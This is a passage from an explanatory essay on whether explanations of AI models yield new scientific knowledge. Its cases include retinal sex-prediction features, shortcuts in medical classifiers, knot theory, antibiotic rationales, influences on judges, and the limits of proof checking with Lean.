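The five surviving effects are small, and some of the evidence for them is weak. The published p-values fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the researchers had fixed the directions beforehand. With two-sided tests, the p-values for total vessel length and upper-quadrant coverage would have been about 0.09 and 0.10, above the threshold for significance. The 400 photographs also came from only 297 patients, according to the earlier version. A person's two eyes resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the evidence look somewhat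 stronger than it is.

The second test was harder than it needed to be in one respect. The Vancouver patients in the training data were 82 years old on average, and those in the test photographs were 43. A difference found in both groups is less likely to be a peculiarity of the training set, but some of the failed claims might still be true of older people.

Phases 3 and 4 tested claims about eyes but not about the network. Nobody thinned the vessels in a photograph to see whether the network's output moved towards "female". The five differences may therefore be real but contribute little to the network's output.

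They are also only partly new. Yamashita and colleagues had already reported differences in the vessels, the disc and the colour of the surrounding area, though Delavari and colleagues object that the earlier study tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 40 measurements with no real differences would produce about two false positives.

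### Training ophthalmologists

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could use the features. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists next took a lesson of about 15 minutes, with a short illustrated presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and then judged 100 pairs without feedback. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs did the same.

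| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before the lesson, neither group was reliably better than chance. The ophthalmologists improved by 14.3 percentage points, but they still chose wrongly in about a third of the pairs. Their effect size is very large by the usual standards (d = 2.63), even though their accuracy was modest, because nearly everyone improved by a similar amount. The standard deviation between people was about 5.4 points, and 14.3 / 5.4 is about 2.6. After training, the ophthalmologists differed so little that luck over 100 pairs could account for all of the variation between them.

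Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job that supposedly takes long experience. Novices who learned one simple distinguishing feature soon matched the professionals. The hard part of such tasks may be finding the feature, and networks could help with that.

It is less clear that the named features produced the improvement. Suppose the measurements follow bell curves and the test pairs resembled the 400 photographs. Someone who used a feature of effect size d perfectly would then choose correctly with probability

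Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the number of nodes, the best of the five, this is 58%. If all five features were independent, their combined d would be 0.55, the square root of the sum of the squares, and the probability would be 65%. They are far from independent, since the nodes and branches of a vessel graph largely count the same thing, so the realistic limit is probably lower. Yet people with 15 minutes of training scored 66%.

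They may have judged the prominence of vessels better than the measurements did. Or they may have learned something else from the practice pairs, where they were told the correct answer each time. A control group that practised with feedback but never saw the presentation would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, as would a group that saw a presentation about the features that failed.

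Dieck and colleagues had a less encouraging result with a different feature. They covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc changed the output most. After inspecting hundreds of photographs, they chose as their feature the angle between two veins that leave the disc towards the nose. They built an online quiz with a tutorial, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%.

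The quiz used single photographs, which are harder to judge than pairs. On the same bell-curve assumptions, someone who picks the man in 66% of pairs would classify about 61% of single photographs correctly, so the format explains only part of the gap. People who take an online quiz may also try less hard than participants in a laboratory study. Still, the result suggests that a statistically significant feature can be nearly useless to the person applying it.

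### How much of the performance the features recover

A true and teachable feature may account for only a small part of what a network can do. Recovery is the share of the network's performance above chance that the named features reproduce:

recovery = (AUC of the named features − 0.5) / (AUC of the network − 0.5).

Yamashita and colleagues combined human-named features, such as the shape of the disc and the paths of the main vessels, in a simple statistical model with an AUC of 0.78. Poplin's AUC was 0.97. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the named features recover 0.28 / 0.47, or about 60%, of Poplin's performance.

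That figure is only an illustration, because the datasets are different. According to Korot and colleagues, Yamashita's model was built from 111 images of people with an average age of 26, whereas Poplin's network was tested on people about 30 years older. Sex differences might be easier or harder to see in young, healthy eyes. A fair estimate would require applying the named features and the network to the same photographs.

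Recovery also depends heavily on the network AUC used as the standard, because people can match a weak network and still miss most of the information a strong one uses. In a test with pairs, a person's accuracy can be compared directly with an AUC, so the ophthalmologists' 65.9% counts as 0.659. Delavari and colleagues conclude that people did about as well as the network and may have learned all they could from it. That is true if the standard is the network's AUC of 0.66 on the public collection, but recovery is 70% against its 0.73 in Vancouver and 34% against Poplin's 0.97.

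High recovery doesn't make an explanation faithful, either. The named features might predict sex as accurately as the network does, even if the network relies on other features. It would help to check whether the two sets of predictions are wrong on the same photographs. If predictions from the vessel measurements are wrong on 100 photographs and the network gets 80 of those right, the network must be using something else as well.

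### Editing one attribute at a time

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) used counterfactual images from a method called StylEx to try to show what matters in an image as well as where it is.

The method starts with a trained classifier C. The researchers then train an image generator G on the same photographs. G's images must look realistic, each must resemble the photograph it reconstructs, and C's output for the reconstruction must be close to its output for the original. The last requirement pushes G to preserve details that affect C's output, even if a person would overlook them.

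The generator builds each image from a long list of numbers, s, and ideally each number controls one visual attribute. To find the attributes that matter, the researchers change one number at a time:

effect of attribute i = C(G(s with sᵢ changed by a·σᵢ)) − C(G(s)),

where σᵢ is how much that number usually varies between images and a is a fixed factor. They repeat this for many photographs, count how often the classifier's probability changes by more than 0.15, and keep the attributes with the highest counts. They discard any that raise the probability in some images and lower it in others.

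If raising one number increases the probability of "male" from 0.40 to 0.60, the two generated images show what produced the increase. Because the other numbers stay the same, people are more likely to notice a subtle change than if everything changed at once.

Lang and colleagues showed these pairs to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers. The clinicians proposed what each attribute was, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier. The eight tasks used photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. The panel recognised several textbook signs, such as the spokes of a cataract and an enlarged heart, which suggests the method can find real features. There were also attributes that nobody could describe or make sense of, even while watching the image change.

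The classifier predicted sex with an AUC of 0.94. One attribute made the vessels of the choroid, a layer behind the retina, more visible as the probability of "male" rose. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel thought that short-sightedness or pigmentation might be distributed differently among the men and women in the dataset, and asked for more research.

So three networks trained on the same task have produced at least three leads: the angle between veins, the extent of the retinal vessels, and the visibility of the choroid. They can all be right, because different networks may rely on different cues when several are available. A network can also learn only from the cues that remain after the images are processed. Dieck and colleagues evened out the colours of their photographs before training, and they believe this is why they found no colour difference.

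Lang and colleagues stopped where Delavari's second phase ends, with hypotheses. Nobody on the panel measured the choroid in new photographs.

### Shortcuts

An edited image can show that an attribute changes the classifier's output, but not that the attribute has anything to do with the body. Lang and colleagues had a classifier predict low haemoglobin, the main sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted probability.

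Removing someone's make-up would change the output and leave their blood exactly as it was. The likely explanation is that low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Eyeliner is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the data at hand for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon of interest. Sex and age are confounders here, because they are associated with both the make-up and the blood level. (Dieck and colleagues mention a half-serious theory that traces of mascara had given away the sex of Poplin's patients.)

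The researchers could check this because they had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the eyeliner attribute raised its probability of "female" too. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the classifier's accuracy came from make-up. To find out, someone could test the classifier only on women of similar age who wear no make-up. If its AUC fell from 0.79 to nearly 0.5, doctors would have been learning little from it that wasn't already in the patient's record.

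Other attributes reflected how hospitals work. The apparent exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether the classifier called it abnormal, although the paper is inconsistent about whether under- or over-exposure had this effect. The panel attributed the effect to portable machines, which staff often use for the sickest patients and whose images vary more in quality. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for portable and standard views, so that neither can rely on the type of machine.

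A feature can even predict the opposite of what it usually indicates. A pale ring around the cornea is a common sign of age, and average blood sugar rises with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were probably healthier than older diabetics in general.

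Race is the hardest case to interpret. Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can recognise a patient's recorded race in medical images. Lang and colleagues trained a similar classifier on chest X-rays from Boston, and it identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96. More conspicuous bones raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black, which may reflect denser bone. The panel stressed that race is a social category and that nutrition, environment or unmeasured features of the data could produce such a difference, so the result is not evidence of a biological cause.

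Another attribute shows how easily a panel can explain a result after seeing it. A higher collarbone lowered the probability of "Black". The panel would have expected it to raise the probability, because a high collarbone is typical of portable X-rays taken in bed and Black patients have higher rates of hospitalisation. The panel then pointed out that this dataset had relatively more White patients among the portable images. That may well be the reason, but the panel could have explained either result, so its explanation needs a further test. If it is right, a high collarbone should raise the probability of "Black" in a classifier newly trained on a dataset with relatively more Black patients among the portable images.

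Delavari and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts by removing every photograph with signs of eye disease before training. This was a reasonable precaution, because a network shown diseased eyes might infer sex from the damage. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* notes that diabetes is more common in men, while women are diagnosed later and with more severe disease.

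Age is unlikely to explain the five surviving differences, because the ages of men and women did not differ significantly in the photographs for phases 3 and 4. It was a possible shortcut because women were on average 2.7 years older than men in the public part of the training data, and Poplin's network could also estimate age from the retina. Magnification is harder to rule out, because the researchers adjusted the size of the disc for differences in the camera's view but appear to report total vessel length as a plain count of pixels.

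### Asking specialists to name a machine's groups

All of these networks learned from labels. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024) trained a network without labels, so that it would not be limited to categories doctors already use. They were studying age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, as part of a larger project called PINNACLE. Their images were OCT scans, which use light to show the retina in cross-section.

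The team took 46,496 scans from 3,456 people and made two altered versions of each, for example by cropping, rotating or brightening it. They trained a network to produce similar internal features for both versions, which teaches it to ignore whatever the alterations change and keep the rest. People choose the alterations by judging what is irrelevant, so if a disease slightly changed the overall brightness of a scan, this network would learn to ignore that change.

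A standard algorithm then grouped scans with similar features into 30 clusters. Two teams of retinal specialists worked separately. For each cluster, they looked at ten scans from different patients, described what most of them had in common, and checked the description against ten more.

The teams agreed on 27 of the 30 clusters. Four of these concerned the quality or position of the scan, and 23 concerned the disease. Of the 23, seven matched features in established grading systems, and 16 were combinations or subtypes that the systems don't use. Researchers were already discussing some of the 16, so a cluster's absence from the grading systems doesn't mean it is new. The specialists were most interested in a cluster with severe tissue loss and a thick choroid, because such loss usually occurs with a thin choroid.

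Agreement between the teams is good evidence that the clusters contain something visible, but as a test it favours signs that specialists can already describe. If a cluster had been based on a pattern that has no name, both teams would probably have called it mixed, as they did with the remaining three. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that those three might be miscellaneous leftovers or contain signs that everyone missed. In *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues describe a similar limit in a related technique, which finds established signs with strong contrast and clear outlines but struggles with less distinct ones.

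Holland and colleagues used the same patients to compare the clusters with current grading and with a black-box model that used all of the network's features. That makes recovery easier to estimate than it was for sex prediction. Since they measured average error, where lower is better, the formula becomes

recovery = (baseline error − error with clusters) / (baseline error − error of black-box model),

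with a baseline that used only age and sex.

| Prediction | Age and sex | Current grading | Clusters | Black box | Recovery by clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to any late-stage disease | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Years to the "wet" form | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Years to the "dry" form | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 78% |
| Current vision, in letters on an eye chart | 19.1 | 18.4 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 84% |

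The clusters did much better than current grading at estimating how well a patient sees now. Their advantage in predicting the onset of late-stage disease was 0.01 years, or about four days, which is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The black box was itself only 18 days more accurate than a prediction from age and sex, so the clusters had little performance to recover.

These percentages come from predictions that used a computed measure of each scan's similarity to every cluster, not the specialists' descriptions of the clusters. To find out how well the descriptions support the same predictions, researchers would have to ask doctors to sort new scans using only the written descriptions, then repeat the predictions with the doctors' labels.

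### Explanations in a doctor's hands

A clinical test has to separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of seeing the model's answer. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* is designed to do this for the detection of early diabetic damage to the retina. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs first without the model, then with its answer and confidence, and then with the addition of up to 12 boxes around the areas that contributed most to the answer. The last two conditions differ only in the boxes, so comparing them isolates what the explanation adds.

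The title reports faster and more accurate screening, but the study had only six readers, at least three of whom were also authors of the study. Ophthalmologists also know what diabetic damage looks like, so they can judge these boxes, but that knowledge wouldn't help them judge a box offered as the reason for classifying a healthy retina as male.

Delavari and colleagues say the clinical value of their method is unproven. They hope to apply it to conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, where a sign in the retina could matter a great deal. The same four phases would apply, but the data would be harder to get. Hospitals record the sex of almost every patient, whereas a study of early Alzheimer's might have to follow people for years to learn which of them had it.

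## Scientific discovery: testing explanations by experiment

If a network learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from the retina and researchers then identified the sign it used, the explanation wouldn't automatically deserve credit for the discovery. The researchers might have found the same sign by measuring every vessel in the eye and comparing people with and without the disease. An explanation is useful for discovery if it leads to a prediction, experiment or theorem that nobody would otherwise have come up with, and if the ideas it suggests succeed more often than those from a fair alternative method.

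The first half of this definition follows Orgad and colleagues, who count an insight as actionable only if it leads people to make decisions they wouldn't have made otherwise. They also complain that researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other, and cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting or fine-tuning a language model often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Instead of using an explanation, a scientist could ordinarily use the model's predictions alone, run a conventional statistical analysis, or follow an expert's hunch.

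Suppose a laboratory is looking for compounds that kill a bacterium. Of every 100 compounds it tests, 1 works if it picks them at random and 12 work if it picks those that a model scores highly. If chemists also see which part of each molecule the model relied on, 20 work. The model accounts for the rise from 1 to 12, and the explanation for the rise from 12 to 20. In general,

value added by the explanation = success rate with model and explanation − success rate with model alone.

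Testing 100 compounds in each group wouldn't be enough to establish this. Even if the explanation were useless, a gap of 8 points or more would appear by chance about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold, the laboratory would need about 330 compounds per group. The need to test so many compounds may be one reason scientists rarely make the comparison.

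### A theorem about knots

The research on knots that Duede discusses is the best-documented case. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that predicts a knot's signature, an integer, from about a dozen geometric measurements of the knot. The network was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2.

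To find out which measurements mattered, they computed

rᵢ = average over knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's prediction error and xᵢ is one of the measurements. A high value means that small changes in the measurement change the error a lot. Three numbers stood out, and together they describe one shape. If someone cuts open the surface of a tube around the knot and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram. One side, λ, is the distance along the knot. The other, μ, goes around the tube, and because it usually slants, it takes two numbers to describe. A second network that received only these three numbers did as well as the original.

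The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a quantity they called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²,

where Re(μ) is the part of μ that runs parallel to λ. The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle and grows as it leans over. A straight-line fit using the slope alone also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy. In the terms used earlier for the retina, the named feature recovered all of the network's performance above the baseline.

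The signature is roughly half the slope. For a knot listed as 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the signature is −8. The researchers' first conjecture was that the error is never much larger than the knot's volume (a measure of the space around it):

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂,

for some fixed numbers c₁ and c₂. Several large datasets supported it, including about 1.7 million catalogued knots and a million random ones. It was still false. The researchers refuted it by building some 36,000 unusual knots for that purpose.

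Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, explain why it fails. If three strands of a knot run in the same direction and someone adds a full twist to them, the slope changes by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8. The gap therefore grows by about 1 with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ can keep up. The researchers replaced the conjecture with a theorem:

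|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³.

The injectivity radius measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its tightest point, and it shrinks in the heavily twisted knots. The theorem covers every hyperbolic knot, a class that includes most knots, whereas the network's accuracy was evidence only about knots like those in its data. The theorem doesn't give the value of c. Calculations suggested that 0.3 might be large enough, but nobody had proved this.

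The explanation clearly led to a result, but it is less clear how much credit it deserves. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) credits the attribution scores with determining all four quantities in the theorem. That can't be right, because the signature was what the network had to predict, and the slope didn't exist until the mathematicians defined it. The scores did help with the injectivity radius, which ranked among the next most important measurements.

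Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, goes further, arguing that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. Deep learning is most useful when a problem has thousands of inputs and no small group of them determines the answer. Here, only three of about twelve inputs mattered, the formula was fairly simple, and nearly three million examples were available. Davis also points out that the network had no part in defining the slope, creating the unusual knots or proving the theorem. He regards it as one more tool for experimental mathematics, and thinks the publicity gave everyone involved a reason to exaggerate its role.

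Davis is probably right about the statistics, though a basic linear regression on the three raw numbers would have struggled, because the slope multiplies and divides them. He didn't run the alternative, and Davies and colleagues don't report one. It would be easy to try, since they published notebooks for regenerating their results and say the models train within several hours on one graphics processor. Someone could remove each of the twelve measurements in turn, retrain, and see whether the same three stand out. If they did, attribution would have saved a few days of computing, which is useful but much less than the headlines suggested.

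### An unexpected pattern in rearrangements

The same project produced a second result, which can be credited more clearly to the explanation. It concerns the ways of rearranging a row of N objects. For certain pairs of rearrangements, mathematicians can draw a graph of the steps that lead from one to the other and compute a short formula called a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. A conjecture, then about 40 years old, holds that the shape of the graph alone determines the polynomial. The largest graph in the data has 362,880 points, so people can't develop a feel for such graphs by looking at them.

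Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph, then kept the 1% of points with the highest attribution scores. Each line between points stands for swapping two positions in the row, but the network never received this information. Swaps involving the first or last position were more common among the lines joining the high-scoring points than in random samples of the same size. The pattern persisted when the researchers retrained the network ten times.

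The mathematicians hadn't expected this. It led them to a way of splitting each graph into two simpler parts, and to a proof that the polynomial can be calculated from them. Davis accepts that ordinary statistics wouldn't have worked here, because the inputs are enormous and their relation to the answer is complicated.

The result is incomplete because a graph can often be split in several ways, and Davis explains that the proof shows one of them works but gives no method for finding it from the graph. The researchers conjecture that every such split works, which would settle the original conjecture. They checked that this holds for all of the roughly three million cases with up to seven objects and for more than 130,000 larger ones. This is encouraging, but the false conjecture about knots had also held in millions of examples.

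The random samples show that the attribution scores contain information, but not whether mathematicians with the scores make faster progress than those without them. Before the scores became useful, the researchers tried different ways of presenting the graph to the network, and some gave much better predictions than others. Davis asks how many they tried and how many worked. Without those numbers, it is hard to estimate how often this approach would succeed on another problem.

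### Antibiotics from parts of molecules

A chemist who gets an idea from a model has to make or buy the compound and test it, whereas a mathematician can rely on a proof. Wong and colleagues (2024) used graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict which compounds would act against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, without being toxic to human cells.

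To explain a prediction, the researchers looked for the part of the molecule responsible for it. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method related to the one AlphaGo used to explore moves. The search trims a molecule step by step to find a small piece that the model still predicts to be active, which the researchers call a rationale. This resembles the sufficiency test for words in a text.

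Compounds that share a rationale form a possible structural class. The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were disproportionately likely to belong to these classes. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and the bacteria did not develop substantial resistance. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with skin and thigh infections.

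This is strong evidence that the whole procedure found something real. The evidence for the explanations is weaker, because a rationale is by definition something the model scores highly. Suppose 12 of 40 compounds with a rationale were active (30%), compared with 24 of 240 without one (10%). If the 40 compounds also had higher predicted activity, a chemist might have done just as well by testing the compounds the model ranked highest. A fairer comparison would pair compounds with equal scores, one with a rationale and one without. Under the earlier assumptions, this would require about 660 compounds, more than twice as many as the researchers tested.

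A model can also lead people to a useful antibiotic with an unfamiliar structure without giving any explanation. The standard example is halicin, which an earlier team found with deep learning. The review gives halicin's Tanimoto similarity to known antibiotics as about 0.21. This measure is intersection over union, applied here to the structural features of two molecules. The low figure measures only how different halicin looks from older drugs. The review treats it as evidence that the discovery lacked a mechanistic explanation, but a chemist could understand a very unusual molecule perfectly well.

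The rationales seem most useful after the first success because, unlike a prediction about one compound, a rationale implies that other molecules with the same piece should work and that altering the piece should weaken them. Chemists can test both implications. MIT News reports that the laboratory of James Collins, one of the researchers, is designing further drug candidates based on the findings.

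A rationale, the highlighted piece of a molecule, shows what the model responds to but doesn't explain how the compound kills bacteria. Wong told MIT News that there was "pretty strong evidence" that this class of compounds disrupts the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane that bacteria use as a source of energy. Researchers have to study bacteria to establish this, because a model could recognise an effective structure without representing anything about membranes.

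### What influences a judge

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a neural network to predict the decision using only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot. The face accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions.

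The face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions, which can be a small part of the total variation. If an algorithm with all the available information could explain 20% of the total, the face would account for up to 10%.

Modeling judges' decisions looks like an emulation task, but it can still reveal something new because judges may not know what influences them. Asking them for their reasons would be a particularly bad test of an explanation, since a judge swayed by a face would be unlikely to mention it.

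The researchers generated pairs of faces that differed in the network's predicted chance that a judge would jail the person. They showed these pairs to people and asked what had changed. Two of the resulting descriptions, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", went with a lower predicted chance of jail. The researchers then had these features rated in real photographs and found that they predicted judges' decisions in fresh data.

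This resembles Lang and colleagues' work on medical images, but adds an important test on fresh data. If a name that people gave to a generated picture describes an artefact of the image generator, it should fail when other people apply it to real faces.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the two features were new, and report that demographics and earlier psychology don't account for them and that experts didn't already know about them. Researchers could measure what the generated faces added by showing another group pairs of real mug shots, one of a person who was jailed and one of a person who was released, and asking them to name the difference. This group would probably do worse, because real pairs differ in hundreds of ways, but it would be useful to know how much worse.

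The test on fresh data also does not show that grooming influences judges. A well-groomed defendant may be more likely to have a job or a lawyer, or may behave differently in court. Researchers could test this by giving judges identical case files with one of two edited photographs, assigned at random. If the photographs differed only in grooming, any difference in the decisions would come from grooming.

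Ludwig and Mullainathan present the procedure as general and suggest using it on satellite images, mobile phone data and news headlines. Faces may be an easy case, though, because most people have many words for describing a face and few for describing a change in a time series of prices.

### Models of DNA

Biological foundation models are trained on large biological datasets without labels for a particular task. The Arc Institute and its partners released one such model, Evo 2, in 2025, trained on DNA from a very wide range of organisms. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2's activations and found features that respond to the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

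Biologists already knew about these structures, so finding them checks the method and shows that the model can learn real biology from sequences alone. A feature would suggest something new if it responded where existing maps of the genome show nothing. For example, the feature for viral DNA might respond to an unmarked stretch of a bacterium's genome. The stretch might be the remains of an undescribed virus, or the feature might be wrong. To find out, a biologist would have to compare the stretch with the genomes of related bacteria or try to activate the virus.

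In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire, with the biotechnology company Prima Mente, proposed a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's disease. They had studied a model that uses DNA fragments from blood, and its predictions seemed to depend heavily on the fragments' lengths. This kind of explanation is useful because anyone can measure fragment lengths without the model.

The pattern could also be a shortcut that reflects differences between clinics rather than Alzheimer's, because the way a clinic stores and processes blood affects the fragments in a sample. To confirm the pattern, researchers would need to fix a rule based on fragment length and apply it to patients from other clinics whose staff had handled every sample the same way. They should also compare the rule with existing blood tests for Alzheimer's and with an analysis that looked for differences in fragment length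 without using the model.

Explanations sometimes come too late to help with a discovery. The internal signals Anthropic linked to the ART enzymes account for something its agents had already noticed. The signals would help with discovery if biologists used them to search other genomes and found arrays that a standard repeat-detection program had missed.

### Conditions for a convincing experiment

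These cases suggest that researchers testing an explanation should write down their hypothesis before they see the results. Chemists who already know which compounds worked can nearly always find a structural feature that several of those compounds share, and then define the structural class to fit them. Ludwig and Mullainathan's method makes this harder, because people have to name the feature before anyone checks it against new decisions.

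The new data should also differ from the old data in ways that matter. New photographs from the same county can show that a pattern arose by chance, but they can't show that it reflects a habit peculiar to that county's judges. Testing millions of ordinary knots didn't disprove the false conjecture because the counterexamples were a different kind of knot. Researchers who understand their hypothesis well enough should look for the cases most likely to disprove it.

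An intervention gives stronger evidence than further observation. A chemist can alter the highlighted piece of a molecule and leave the rest alone. The experiment is most informative if a rival explanation predicts a different result. For example, compounds that disrupt membranes are often greasy, so the piece might matter only because it makes the molecule greasier. To test this, chemists could compare two equally greasy compounds, only one of which contains the piece. If both kill bacteria, the piece is probably less important than it seemed.

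Researchers should also count the suggestions that failed. If a team follows up 20 suggestions and publishes only the one that worked, readers see one success out of one, when the real rate is 5%. A low rate can still be worthwhile if each test is quick, as it usually is with computed knots, but much less so if each test requires a clinical trial.

Mengaldo, who alone wrote the section on explainable AI for science in *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025), complains that researchers often skip checks of this kind. His standards are causality, accuracy, reproducibility and understandability, and he writes that studies frequently fall short of them. He says researchers often don't discuss causality at all, and assume that an explanation method's output is correct and reproducible. He gives no count of how many studies fail, so "frequently" is his judgment, though it is consistent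 with the missing comparisons in the cases above.

Mengaldo defines an understandable explanation as one that fits the concepts experts in the field use, but an explanation of machine-unique knowledge may not fit them at first. For example, knot theorists didn't use the concept of natural slope before 2021. A better standard would be whether experts can come to understand the explanation and use it.

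### Learning from a model through its causes

In January 2026, Vinuesa, Mengaldo and a third researcher made a broader case for learning from models that outperform people. They argue that explanations should be combined with causal reasoning, because science and engineering depend on knowing what will happen if someone intervenes.

The SURD method divides the causes of an outcome into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. If two sensors always give the same reading, their information is redundant. If a light is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, the switches are synergistic, because you learn nothing about the light from either switch alone. An explanation that gives each input a separate score can easily misrepresent both cases.

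SURD takes too much computation to run on every point of a complex physical system such as turbulent air. Vinuesa and colleagues therefore propose compressing the system into a few variables with an autoencoder, using SURD to find the causes among those variables, and using SHAP to map the result back to physical space. However, the compression might lose a cause, and SHAP is among the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues found unreliable for predicting what happens when an input changes. SURD also works from recorded data, so the causes it identifies remain hypotheses until someone tests them by intervening on the system.

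Vinuesa and colleagues prefer simple mechanisms to closer fits to the data, but the historical example they use as support is weak. They say that Kepler's elliptical orbits were less accurate than Ptolemy's system but revealed a simpler structure, when Kepler's predictions of planetary positions were considerably better.

Their best evidence comes from research they cite on reducing drag, the resistance that a fluid exerts on a surface moving through it. The researchers had a controller learn by trial and error to adjust the flow near the surface. They used SHAP to identify the structures in the turbulent flow that mattered most, then rewarded the controller for acting on them. This worked better than the obvious approach of rewarding it directly for lowering drag.

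Unlike the research on knots and antibiotics, this study compares results with and without the explanation, and it measures a physical outcome. Vinuesa and colleagues conclude that the second reward treats the root of the problem and the first only the symptom. They may be right, but the second reward might also work better just because many structures give the controller more detailed feedback than a single number for drag. To find out, researchers could train two more controllers, rewarding one for acting on an equal number of structures that fluid dynamicists already study and the other for acting on structures chosen at random. If the controller that used SHAP still reduced drag the most, the explanation would have identified something about the flow that the other methods had missed.

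## Checking answers that experts cannot judge themselves

Reducing drag is difficult, but engineers can easily measure whether a controller has done it. Many other answers are easier to check than to find. Someone trying to factor 8,051 could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd, 83. Anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can check it with one multiplication, without trusting the person or program that found it.

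A chess player can confirm that a move forces checkmate in three by going through the replies. No one can check AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol this way, because showing that it was the best of more than 300 possible moves would require playing out more continuations than anyone could.

When experts can't judge an answer directly, a formal proof is the strongest check, because it covers every case in the statement and a computer can check each step. The next strongest is a decisive experiment, like the laboratory tests of antibiotics, which compares the answer with what actually happens, but only in the cases tested. Consistency checks compare a system's answers with each other, which can expose an error but can't confirm that an answer is right. Another model's opinion is usually the weakest check, since that model may make the same mistake or be worse at the task.

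### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and a few accepted axioms. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote it. The proof must not add its own axioms or use the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a step unproved.

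Lean's kernel checks the theorem exactly as written, which may not be what its author meant. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because none of them is negative. A careless author could prove a statement about differences that is true only because of this convention. Someone who knows the subject therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

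Lean also doesn't check a proof written in ordinary mathematical language. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. A user who checked only whether Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original proof was right.

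Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, a problem no program can solve in general. The result concerns all possible texts, and experts can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

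The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether smooth motion can break down under them is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. A system of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

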